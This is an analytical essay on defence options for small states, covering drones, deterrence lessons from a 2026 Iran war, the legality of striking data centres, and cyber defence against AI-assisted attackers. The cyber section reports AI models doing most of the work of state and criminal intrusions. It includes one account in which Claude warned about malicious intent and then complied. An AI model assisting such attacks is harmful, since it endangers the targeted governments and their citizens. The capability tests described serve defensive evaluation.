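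Taiwan has had more difficulty producing drones. Its government set a target of 180,000 a year by 2028, but its companies made only around 10,000 in 2024. Ukraine makes that many in about nine hours, at the rate Zelensky gave. Taiwan also continued to buy fighter jets and tanks, partly because China could blockade or bombard the island without landing on it, and beach defences would be little help against that.

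Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed in January 2024 to build a line of bunkers, anti-tank obstacles and ammunition stores along their borders with Russia and Belarus. Estonia planned 600 bunkers for about 60 million euros, or 100,000 euros each. In December 2025 all three left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Those mines are among the cheapest ways to slow infantry, but they can kill civilians for decades afterwards. Because the three countries do not expect to defeat Russia alone, they hope to hold its forces near the border until their NATO allies arrive. A state with no allies would need more of all these defences.

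In Sudan, one of the poorest countries to fight a drone war, both sides have imported their drones. Feldstein told Bateman that drones from Turkey, Egypt and Iran helped the army retake the capital, Khartoum, in 2025. The Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army, then used Chinese Wing Loong II drones to help capture the city of El Fasher. Feldstein says the UAE supplied them, which the UAE denies. The group has also struck Port Sudan, more than 1,000 kilometres from territory it holds.

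The drones used in Sudan were mostly large aircraft that can cost millions of dollars each, and both sides used them to attack. The war is therefore a poor test of cheap territorial defence, though it does show the risk of relying on it. Feldstein thinks drones make it very hard to gain ground when two evenly matched forces have equal numbers of them. But drones can help the attacker when one side has a new supply and the other has weak air defences, as at El Fasher.

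### Parts, crews and an attacker with its own drones

Most countries that assemble drones depend on China for some parts. Feldstein says Ukraine relied heavily on Chinese consumer drones early in the war and later learned to make some components itself. China has restricted exports of drones and certain parts since 2023. This dependence is most obviously dangerous for Taiwan, which can't expect its enemy to keep supplying motors and batteries. Avoiding Chinese parts has made Taiwan's drones more expensive.

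Drones stockpiled before a war go out of date quickly. New jamming can make last year's radios useless, and AI guidance solves only part of the problem because the drone still has to reach the target area and the pilot has to find something to lock on to. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, cheap weapons give an advantage only to armed forces that can replace and adapt them quickly. A country may do better to stockpile motors, explosives and batteries, and to assemble small batches of drones each year so that workers and pilots stay in practice.

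Crews also have to know what they are shooting at. In the crowded skies over Kuwait, air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake. CSIS recommends software that combines data from radar, cameras and microphones into one picture. It also recommends regular exercises against large simulated attacks.

The attacker can mass-produce drones too. The United States copied the Shahed and had its own version, LUCAS, ready for use in Iran after eighteen months of development. Russia has announced a goal of building up to 1,000 of its Shahed-type drones a day. It launched nearly 7,500 in May 2026, when Ukraine's interception rate peaked at about 95 per cent. About 375 still got through, or about 12 a day.

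Russia then switched to drones with jet engines, which can outrun Ukraine's interceptors. A Ukrainian air force spokesman told Rushton that Russia launched five times as many jet drones in July as in June, and that on some days they made up two-thirds of the total. Ukrainian firms are working on faster interceptors, and the Ukrainian official Kyrylo Budanov told Euronews in *Ukraine's partners could access new tech to counter jet-powered drones* (2026) that partners might get access to new technology against these drones. The ratios in the table therefore apply to a particular drone at a particular time. A Gulf state that signed a ten-year agreement for today's interceptors would be wise to ensure it covers their successors.

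An attacker can also bomb the factories. War on the Rocks' *The Arsenal as the Battlefield* describes this as an open aim of the American campaign in Iran, where Central Command wanted to eliminate the country's wider military manufacturing. But Iran was still building missiles in November. Drone assembly is easier to spread among small workshops than missile production, though a small state may have only one or two plants that can make motors or explosives, and no distant region to move them to.

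If every government in a region buys cheap weapons for defence, each may still see its neighbours' weapons as a threat. Feldstein fears that Gulf states could begin making huge numbers of drones to use against Iran or one another. The Gulf states have announced or approved more than $5 billion in defence contracts since the war began, according to *Мільярди на захист від дронів* (Шподарева, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. What they buy matters as much as how much they spend, because a Shahed can reach a neighbour's capital and an interceptor with a range of a few dozen kilometres can't.

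### Whether small states need longer reach

A defence built from mines, interceptors and short-range drones poses little threat to neighbours, but Javier (2023) argues in *Alternative Options to Strengthen Small State Deterrence* that it also threatens aggressors too little to deter them. Javier, an analyst at the National Defense College of the Philippines, is mainly concerned with island and coastal states. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies published the work as a guest paper.

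Javier's case starts from the assumption behind much territorial defence, that an invader will stop once it has lost enough soldiers. Russia lost tens of thousands of soldiers in 2022 and kept fighting, and a government that controls its press can conceal casualties from the public. An invader that gives up on conquering the whole country may still keep part of it. Taking that part back requires weapons that can hit supplies and headquarters behind the front. Ukraine's successful counter-offensive in September 2022 relied partly on American rockets with a range of 92 kilometres, which Ukraine didn't have when the war began.

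An enemy could also bombard a country like the Philippines from beyond the range of nearly all its weapons, at almost no risk to itself. Javier therefore wants small states to acquire longer-range drones and missiles that can hit the bases used to launch an attack. The Philippines had begun to do this by ordering BrahMos anti-ship missiles with a range of 290 kilometres. For disputes in which China uses fishing boats and coast guard ships to take over waters gradually, Javier recommends a stronger coast guard, because missiles are poorly suited to dealing with fishing boats.

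Hendell, a major in the Pennsylvania Army National Guard, makes a related argument about ground forces in an article for the US Army War College. He has worked with three small allied armies and found that their planning maps were often blank beyond the border, even where an invader would have to assemble and resupply. He wants them to plan surprise attacks there, and cites Ukraine's 2024 offensive into Russia's Kursk region as an example. Ukraine achieved surprise, but Russia had retaken nearly all the territory by the following spring.

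The main objection is that longer-range weapons may provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. Javier recognises this danger and suggests that a state could reassure its neighbours by shrinking its army, since missiles alone can't occupy territory. But he also treats China's angry reaction to Japanese and Australian missile plans as evidence that such weapons deter. China would be just as likely to react angrily if the weapons made it more willing to use force.

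Much depends on whether the missiles could survive a first strike. Suppose a small state keeps four launchers at one known base, and an enemy can find and hit them in minutes. In a crisis the enemy has a reason to destroy them early, and the small state has a reason to fire before that happens. Dozens of cheaper launchers, hidden and spread out, would give both sides more time. Cheap drones make this easier to afford. Ukraine was building about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

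A small state can also choose weapons with a range that fits its purpose. If an invader would have to gather at airfields and rail junctions within 150 kilometres of the border, a weapon that reaches 200 kilometres can disrupt the invasion without threatening a capital 800 kilometres away. Some countries don't have that choice, because the enemy's capital is almost as close as its airfields.

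## Deterrence by threatening costs

Mines and interceptors work by making an attack fail. A state that expects an attack to succeed despite these defenses can threaten the attacker with losses greater than the gains.

Deterrence by punishment requires four things of a weak state. Enough of its weapons must survive the attacker's first strikes, and they must be able to reach something the attacker values. The attacker must believe that the weak state will use them, even though this would invite a heavier attack. The weak state must also be able to withstand that heavier attack, or it will give in before the damage it inflicts has added up.

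Few non-nuclear states had prepared for this as long as Iran. After the 1979 revolution it could no longer get spare parts for its American aircraft, so it began building its own drones and missiles during the war with Iraq. By 2026, according to Feldstein, it had thousands of drones, and some experts put the number as high as 80,000.

### Iran's strikes on bases, energy and shipping

The United States and Israel attacked anyway. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones in the first week, nearly half of the total it launched before the 8 April ceasefire.

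Sources disagree about how many missiles Iran fired. Feldstein counts over 1,300 by the ceasefire, while Scharre, in Foreign Affairs, gives over 2,200. The British foreign secretary told Parliament on 17 March that Iran had fired over 900 missiles across 13 countries, or about 50 a day (Hansard, 2026). Iran would then have had to fire about 18 a day until the ceasefire to reach Feldstein's total, or about 59 a day to reach Scharre's. The Pentagon said in March that missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent. Feldstein's total fits these reports better, unless the British count left out missiles fired at Israel.

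These strikes damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at military sites across the region. Iran destroyed a $540 million E-3 radar aircraft on the ground in Saudi Arabia and the $300 million radar in Jordan, and probably damaged other radars in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It also shot down about two dozen Reaper drones worth more than $700 million. By Scharre's count, seven American service members died. Feldstein thinks Iranian accuracy improved during the war because Russia helped with targeting, help that few small states could expect.

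The equipment losses were small for the United States. The radar aircraft, the Jordanian radar and the Reapers together cost about $1.5 billion, while the United States was spending $1 billion to $2 billion a day on the campaign.

Iran did more damage by attacking the economies of nearby countries, including those that host American bases. It struck over 80 energy facilities and severely damaged about a third of them. Qatar lost 17 per cent of its liquefied natural gas exports, worth $20 billion a year.

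Iran also used mines, drones, small boats and anti-ship missiles to close the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carried about a fifth of the world's oil. It didn't have to sink many ships. Janes' *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) recorded damage to at least three commercial vessels on 1 and 2 March, and insurers were already withdrawing cover or raising premiums. The French officer Grivel had expected this kind of pressure on British shipping to take two or three years.

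### What the war cost Iran

By Feldstein's figures, the war did $270 billion of damage to Iran's economy, equal to 57 per cent of its GDP, and killed at least 1,700 people. Iran also lost most of its senior leaders and much of its navy. The campaign had cost the United States more than $25 billion by mid-May, less than 0.1 per cent of American GDP.

The deadliest reported strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on the first morning. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. Some pupils were still waiting when the explosions came. The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base, and its building had belonged to the base until Iran fenced it off more than a decade earlier. The school taught girls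 and boys in separate rooms, though many reports call it a girls' school.

Iranian officials said the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters, while Iranian state media reported 168 dead. Feldstein writes that it killed over 150 children. The monitoring group Airwars has since named 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Its upper estimate is 168 dead, so even if the 11 unnamed dead were all children, the strike killed at most 134 children. Airwars used public information and had no access to the site, but its list of names is better evidence than the official totals.

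The Associated Press also reported that, according to a US official, an American analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but this never reached the people who prepared the targets. The Pentagon had also cut the office that was updating its list of protected sites. In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the internal inquiry as saying that Washington knew within hours that its forces were responsible. Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and has an obvious interest in this story. The Pentagon could settle the matter by publishing its findings, as members of Congress demanded in July, but it had not done so by late November.

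Iran tried to use the deaths to pressure Washington, and its negotiators called their team "Minab 168". This had little visible effect on President Trump, who said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible. A weak state probably shouldn't count on outrage over civilian deaths to restrain an attacker. It can do more to protect children by keeping schools away from military bases and giving foreign governments an up-to-date list of its schools and hospitals.

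### What Iran's threats achieved

Iran failed to deter the attack, likely in part because its threats lacked credibility. For decades it had threatened to close the strait but had never done so. When the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran gave warning before it fired at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting soon stopped. American and Israeli leaders could reasonably have expected another limited reply. They also thought waiting was unsafe because Iran would become more dangerous.

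There is good evidence that closing the Strait of Hormuz won Iran better terms. Fishman's *Iran Won the Strait of Hormuz. But Can It Keep It?* describes how American aims shifted in the opening weeks of the war between regime change, ending the nuclear programme and disarming Iran. By the time Trump signed a memorandum with Iran on 17 June, his main aim was to reopen the strait, because the closure was rapidly using up the world's oil stocks. Washington offered sanctions relief and lifted the blockade of Iranian ports that it had imposed in April.

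There is less evidence that closing the strait saved Iran's government or stopped the bombing. The bombing might have ended anyway, because by April the United States was running low on high-value targets and its best missiles. Air strikes alone have rarely overthrown a government, so Iran's might have survived even with the strait open.

Iran then tried to turn its wartime leverage into permanent control of the Strait of Hormuz. It planned to charge ships tolls from mid-August, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). It also argued that the ceasefire memorandum let it regulate traffic, and attacked ships that didn't use its corridor. Analysts in Reuters' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) blamed the fraying on the memorandum's vague wording on key points. The United States restored its blockade in July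 and bombed Iran again.

The two sides were still exchanging occasional strikes in late November. On 4 December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, Iran called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, while the US blockade had turned back or diverted at least 163 vessels. But Iran was no longer keeping the strait closed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that American forces had helped 400 million barrels of crude through since early May, and by December the total was 2 billion. If both figures count the same thing, about 11 million barrels a day passed under American protection between July and December, a little over half the prewar flow.

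Iran's attacks on its neighbours also drew retaliatory strikes from Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain, and condemnation from the UN Security Council. But high fuel prices hurt Trump at home, and many observers partly blamed the war when his party lost control of Congress in November. Iran's response may therefore deter the next American president more than it deterred Trump.

### States with no strait to close

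Very few countries sit beside a shipping route that the world can't easily replace. A country doesn't have to be rich to threaten one. The Houthis, an armed group that controls a poor part of Yemen, drove much of the commercial shipping away from the Red Sea in late 2023. But they had Iranian weapons and a coast beside a narrow strait, and a landlocked state or a remote island has no such coast.

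Some countries control exports that others need, but this leverage deters only an attacker that would suffer from its use, or one whose allies would suffer and object. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 70 per cent of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries. It suspended exports in February 2025 to raise the price, which more than doubled within the year. But its control of cobalt hadn't stopped the M23 rebels, whom UN experts say Rwanda backs, from taking the city of Goma a month before the ban. Rwanda doesn't depend on Congolese cobalt the way China's battery makers do.

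Long-range drones are easier to get. Suppose a small state buys 200 Shahed-type drones for $4 million to $10 million and the enemy destroys half of them on the ground. Feldstein considers it enough for Iran's strategy if 10 to 20 per cent of drones get through. At that rate, the remaining 100 would hit 10 to 20 targets. Against defences as good as Ukraine's at their best, about five would get through. Even five hits could badly hurt a neighbour that depends on one refinery and one port, but they would hardly affect the United States, whose territory is far out of range. The small state could reach only nearby bases or American allies, and might make new enemies by attacking them.

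This kind of threat therefore suits a dispute with a neighbour better than a war with a distant great power. Even then, the small state has to survive long enough for the threat to matter, a problem France also faced at Fashoda. Iran's closure of the strait took weeks to run down oil stocks, and nobody occupied Tehran in the meantime. An attacker that can strike 1,000 targets a day could hit every large power station and bridge in a small country within hours and have troops in the capital within days.

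Small states can cheaply prepare for a longer contest by storing fuel and medicine and by arranging for a government in exile to control the country's foreign bank accounts. These steps don't hurt the attacker directly, but they make a threat of later punishment more believable.

### Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the UAE owned by Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone struck nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of armed forces deliberately attacking commercial data centres.

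Cloud companies spread each region's computers over several separate zones so that if an accident disables one, another takes over. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, reports that the strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once, along with one in Bahrain. The Amazon outage affected about 60 services, and people in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Service was still unreliable eleven days later.

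American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to the legal site Lawfare. Iranian news agencies later published a list of dozens of sites in the region that they called "enemy technology infrastructure". Gupta writes that Iran also named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets that month, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Palantir and Oracle.

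The attack probably did very little to weaken American AI. There is no public evidence that the US military used these data centres, and its rules generally require cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own bases. American strikes on Iran continued. The attack was more effective as punishment, because Gulf governments have spent heavily to attract AI companies. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* interprets the attack as part of an effort to restore deterrence by hurting US allies in the Gulf.

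For most small states, the danger of hosting a data centre matters more than the opportunity to attack one. A large data centre is hard to hide and expensive to defend. If a foreign military runs its AI there, the host country may be drawn into that military's war.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

International humanitarian law allows armed forces to attack military objectives but not civilian objects. The only legitimate aim of an attack is to weaken the enemy's military, so destroying a bank's computers to frighten the public or hurt the economy is unlawful. These rules bind both sides no matter who started the war, so a victim of aggression can't bomb its enemy's desalination plants to force it to stop. Water supplies also have special protection.

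Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains how the law applies. A data centre is a military objective if it passes both parts of a test:

1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an "effective contribution to military action".
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

A data centre that runs targeting software during a war would pass both tests. A data centre that only helped to train the software before the war would not, because destroying it now gives the attacker no definite advantage. If the attacker is in doubt, the prevailing view is that it must treat the building as civilian.

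Iranian state television said the strikes aimed to identify how the data centres supported enemy forces, but an army has to establish that before it attacks. Iran's list of companies has a similar flaw. Gupta considers the designation legally arguable, but whether a building is a lawful target depends on its use, and a company's contract with the Pentagon doesn't make all its buildings targets. An office where Microsoft sells software to schools, for example, remains a civilian object.

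Under the dominant view, a building shared by military and civilian users becomes a military objective in its entirety. This would include a data centre with one hall running an army's targeting software and nine serving banks and hospitals. The attacker must still consider whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

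Governments disagree about what to count as harm. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the other nine halls if the attacker can't hit the military hall separately, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. Under both views, foreseeable deaths count, so an attacker would have to consider patients who might die when hospital systems failed. Mere inconvenience, such as being unable to check a bank balance, does not count under either. Under the Red Cross view, a cyber operation would be preferable to a bomb if it could cut off the army's access with less harm.

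In the Amazon case, the arms researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Just Security is more cautious because outsiders don't know who used the sites, but agrees that the strikes broke the law if the sites had no military use. The Lebanese digital rights group SMEX argues that data centres should never be lawful targets. Such a ban would protect civilians better, but it goes further than current law and would let an army shelter its targeting system among civilian servers.

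A host government also has legal duties. It must take feasible steps to protect civilians under its control, which could mean barring military work from data centres that serve hospitals, or moving that work to a separate building. South Korea keeps its defence data in a dedicated centre, so civilian services kept running when North Korea attacked the centre in 2017. A poorer state may not be able to afford a dedicated centre, but it can ban foreign military use in its contract with a cloud company before letting the company build.

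### Cyberattacks and nuclear weapons

A state with no long-range weapons could threaten to retaliate with cyberattacks. During the war, American agencies repeatedly warned that Iranian state hackers were targeting critical infrastructure. AI agents now do much of the skilled work of hacking, so more governments could attempt such attacks.

Cyberattacks are more useful for disruption than for deterrence. A state can parade a missile, but if it reveals how it would break into a power grid, the enemy can fix the weakness. The damage is also hard to predict. In 2012, hackers widely linked to Iran erased the data on about 30,000 of Saudi Aramco's computers, but the oil company kept pumping. Cyberattacks are also subject to the same humanitarian law as other attacks, so one that physically damages a civilian water plant is as unlawful as bombing it.

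The war may persuade some governments that only nuclear weapons are enough to deter an attack. Iran had enriched uranium but no bomb, and the United States and Israel attacked it twice in nine months. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and NATO air power helped to overthrow its leader eight years later. North Korea built a bomb and has not suffered a comparable attack.

But Iran's nuclear programme also helped bring on the attack, since stopping a possible bomb was one of Washington's stated reasons for the war. The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* notes that Iran still denies seeking nuclear weapons. A state trying to build a bomb is in most danger of attack during the years before it has a usable weapon, and AI that finds faint patterns in purchases, travel and satellite images will probably make a secret programme harder to hide. A small state would also risk sanctions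 and losing its allies.

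## Cyber defence against AI-assisted attackers

A serious break-in used to need skilled people at almost every stage. There were far more badly defended networks than people able to attack them, so most of these networks escaped attackers' attention. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call this a form of "security by obscurity" and expect AI to end it.

Much of the argument that AI will expose more targets to cyberattack is economic. Suppose an attempted break-in costs a criminal $5,000 in skilled labour and one attempt in ten works. Each success then has to bring in more than $50,000, which rules out many town councils and small clinics as targets. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $100 and the success rate stays the same, a success only has to bring in just over $1,000. The real change would be smaller, because criminals would still have the cost of collecting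 the ransom or selling the data. Spies don't need to make a profit, but they have also had to choose their targets. An intelligence service with fifty good hackers would leave most small countries' ministries alone, but with AI agents it can try many more of them.

A cyberattack can do enormous damage even if it earns the attackers very little. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them, spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. According to Murphy and Stone, it caused more than $4 billion in losses, while victims paid about $250,000 in ransom.

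AI may also make attackers harder to identify. Investigators look for habits, such as reusing code or working at certain hours, but an AI agent can write new code and run all night. A small state can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it can't name, so it has to rely more on defence.

### Break-ins that used AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows how little human labour an intrusion can now take. It describes a Chinese state group that had Claude do most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations, with few successes. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. At ten minutes per target, one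 operator could handle 48 targets in an eight-hour day.

The attackers relied on a commercial service, which allowed Anthropic to notice the activity, ban the accounts and warn the victims. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers has no supplier watching it.

Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) reports that a small group used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican federal and state agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes an account that says Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. These details come from Gambit Security, an Israeli startup. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, which supports the basic story but doesn't confirm the number of stolen records.

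AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the most useful case for poorer countries. FortiGate is a brand of firewall, a device that controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Over 39 days in January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills got into more than 600 of these firewalls in more than 55 countries. Many were in South Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa.

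The attacker used AI to plan the work and write the software, but didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. The owners had left login pages open to the whole internet, with weak passwords and no second login step. Where owners had kept a network up to date and closed unneeded connections, the attacker usually failed and moved on to an easier one.

Anthropic, Amazon and Gambit all sell AI or security services, so they have something to gain from alarming accounts of AI-assisted attacks. Amazon's evidence is unusually good, though, because the attacker left working files, including notes on failed attempts, on an open server.

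### What the models can do in tests

In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on how well AI models could attack a simulated company network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, over eighteen months the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and the number of steps completed by the best model rose nearly sixfold. A full attempt cost about £65, so trying it against thirty organisations would cost less than £2,000. No public model finished the whole attack, and the models were noisy enough for defenders to detect fairly easily.

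In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold a year.

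Two newer models then exceeded even the faster trend. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks, has about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated those capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks. That is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but it offers defenders little reassurance, because they now have two such models to worry about.

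Anyone can also download a model with some of this ability. Kimi K3, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, came out in July 2026, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights. Before that, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on The Last Ones and on 41 tasks that involved turning a known flaw in browser software into a working attack. The results appear in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

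| Test | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full network attacks in ten attempts | not given | 1 | 6 to 7 |
| Browser tasks with the most serious outcome, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 |

The testers had switched off some safeguards on the American models, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

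The test networks were easier to attack than most real ones. The testers gave each model initial access to a network with a deliberate route through it, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. A ministry with old software and no security staff may have a network much like this, but a bank does not, so the results are probably a better guide to the danger facing poor governments than to the danger facing rich companies.

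AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the four-to-seven-month gap held for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, open-weight models would have caught up with them between August and November. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict this, and Kimi K3 was still well behind them in July.

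Open-weight models can also be very cheap to use. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was worse at the attack, but at that price a criminal looking for any weak network can afford many failed attempts.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives the usual argument that attackers have the advantage because a defender has to protect everything, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose a government has 200 servers and each has a 99 per cent chance of being up to date. The chance that all 200 are up to date is about 13 per cent, so an attacker who can check every server will probably find one that isn't.

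But getting into one server is rarely enough. If an attack takes 32 steps, like the one in AISI's test, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone, the defender has an 81 per cent chance of noticing before the end. With a 1 per cent chance at each step, this falls to 28 per cent. Real steps aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. The defender benefits only if someone reads the alerts.

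According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the technology and security scholar Rebecca Slayton argued in International Security in 2017 that the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs an organisation to build and manage the necessary skills, which varies between organisations. On this view, AI could help a well-run bank more than it helps the bank's attackers, but give attackers the greater benefit against a badly run ministry in the same city.

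Earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe reached a similar conclusion. They found that extra investment tends to favour the attacker when both sides invest little, because the defender probably hasn't found the weakness the attacker discovers. When both invest a lot, it tends to favour the defender, because a fixed system has a limited number of weaknesses and a defender may eventually find them all, although in practice new software keeps adding more.

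Murphy and Stone think this research leaves out "trailing-edge organizations", their term for those that won't or can't respond to a growing threat. Such organisations may be the majority even in rich countries. In a British government survey, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent had adopted a second login step, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

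Well-funded organisations can also fail to fix known flaws. The American credit agency Equifax had an IT department, regular audits and an executive in charge of security. Years before its 2017 breach, an audit found eight problems with how it installed updates and recommended a complete inventory of its computers. Equifax didn't finish the work. When a serious flaw became public in March 2017, its staff fixed the systems they knew about within days but missed one old web application. Intruders began exploiting the flaw in that application in May, and Equifax took about eleven weeks to notice. The intruders stole records on some 148 million Americans, and the company later paid at least $380 million in compensation.

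Murphy and Stone write about companies, and Woodward and Rogoyski extend the argument to states. The comparison mostly holds, since a poor government is likely to have old equipment and to lose its best technicians to private employers. Governments have one advantage over most firms, which is that they can order every ministry to adopt the same rules and share one security team. They have a greater disadvantage in that even a very poor foreign ministry has letters that a hostile neighbour would like to read, whereas a company with nothing worth stealing may be safe from criminals.

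Defensive AI will help some of these governments without any effort on their part. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. The developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it, which protected every user who installed the update. AI can also keep an inventory of machines, which might have caught Equifax's forgotten application, but someone has to adapt that kind of tool to each network.

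IBM found that organisations that extensively used AI and automation in security saved more than $2 million per breach on average. This probably overstates the software's effect, because the organisations that buy it are also likely to have better staff and newer systems.

### What a small government should pay for first

Costa Rica's government declared a national emergency in May 2022 after a ransomware campaign against it. This was six months before the release of ChatGPT, so attackers could already cause a national crisis without today's AI. Costa Rica was then a middle-income country with stable institutions. Many poorer governments would be easier targets, and AI makes it more likely that someone will attack them.

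The cheapest defences would have stopped a good deal of what attackers have done so far. Prices vary between countries, but the order of cost is roughly this:

| Defence | Main cost | What it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| Take login pages off the open internet, change weak passwords and add a second login step | Days or weeks of staff time | Mass break-ins like those on FortiGate firewalls |
| Keep backups that an intruder on the network can't alter | Storage, and practice at restoring data | Ransomware |
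| List every machine and install updates quickly | Permanent technical staff | Attacks like WannaCry and the Equifax breach |
| Monitor networks day and night | At least five analysts, or a contract | Intruders who are already inside |
| Replace old systems and weak encryption | Large projects lasting years | Flaws that nobody will fix |

The UK Government recommends a similar starting point in an open letter to business leaders. It attributes most successful attacks to outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups, and describes certification under its basic security scheme as neither expensive nor difficult for most firms. It also says that certified organisations are significantly less likely to suffer a damaging incident, but careful organisations are more likely to apply for certification, so the scheme may account for only part of the difference.

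Backups need more care than they used to. The FortiGate attacker targeted backup servers. This is a common step before a ransom demand, because a victim that can restore its own files has much less reason to pay. At least one copy should be kept where no account on the ordinary network can change or delete it. Backups don't help if the attacker threatens to publish stolen files.

Each update costs little, but a government can't update a machine it has forgotten, so it has to make an inventory first. WannaCry spread about two months after Microsoft had released the update that would have stopped it. Sometimes a government has to wait for its supplier to provide a fix. When researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, in 2014, some makers of industrial and network equipment took weeks to pass on the fix, and others had gone out of business and never did. A purchasing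 contract can require the supplier to provide updates for the equipment's expected life, which costs far less than replacing the equipment early.

Old encryption can stay in use for a very long time. In 2015, for example, websites still accepted export-grade keys. A government that can't afford to replace all its short keys at once could start with those that verify software updates and official identity documents, because a forged update could give an attacker control of many machines at the same time.

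Small states struggle to monitor their networks around the clock. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes five or six people working 40-hour weeks, allowing for holidays. A national response team, which collects reports of intrusions, warns other possible victims and helps to clean up, can also monitor networks for every ministry, and several small countries could share one.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers have handled earlier cyber crises better together than apart. The case for sharing a cyber defence team is stronger for small states, which have fewer specialists. But members of a shared team learn where each other's networks are weak, so a government wouldn't want to share one with a neighbour it might have to fight.

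Outside help is most useful if a government arranges it before an attack. Murphy and Stone warn that a wave of attacks would make many organisations try to hire the same few specialists at once. A poor government would be outbid, but it could agree in advance on who will come, who pays and which systems they may access. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* and the British agency's guidance are already public and free, and a technician in any country can follow them.

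AI is becoming an affordable defensive tool. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes using it to strengthen systems, detect intruders and automate the response. A small state could start with strengthening its systems by running an open-weight model against a copy of its own network. A long test might cost $50 if prices are close to those AISI found. The state should use a copy because these models can do damage by accident. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. The test is useful only if the government has technicians to fix what the model finds.

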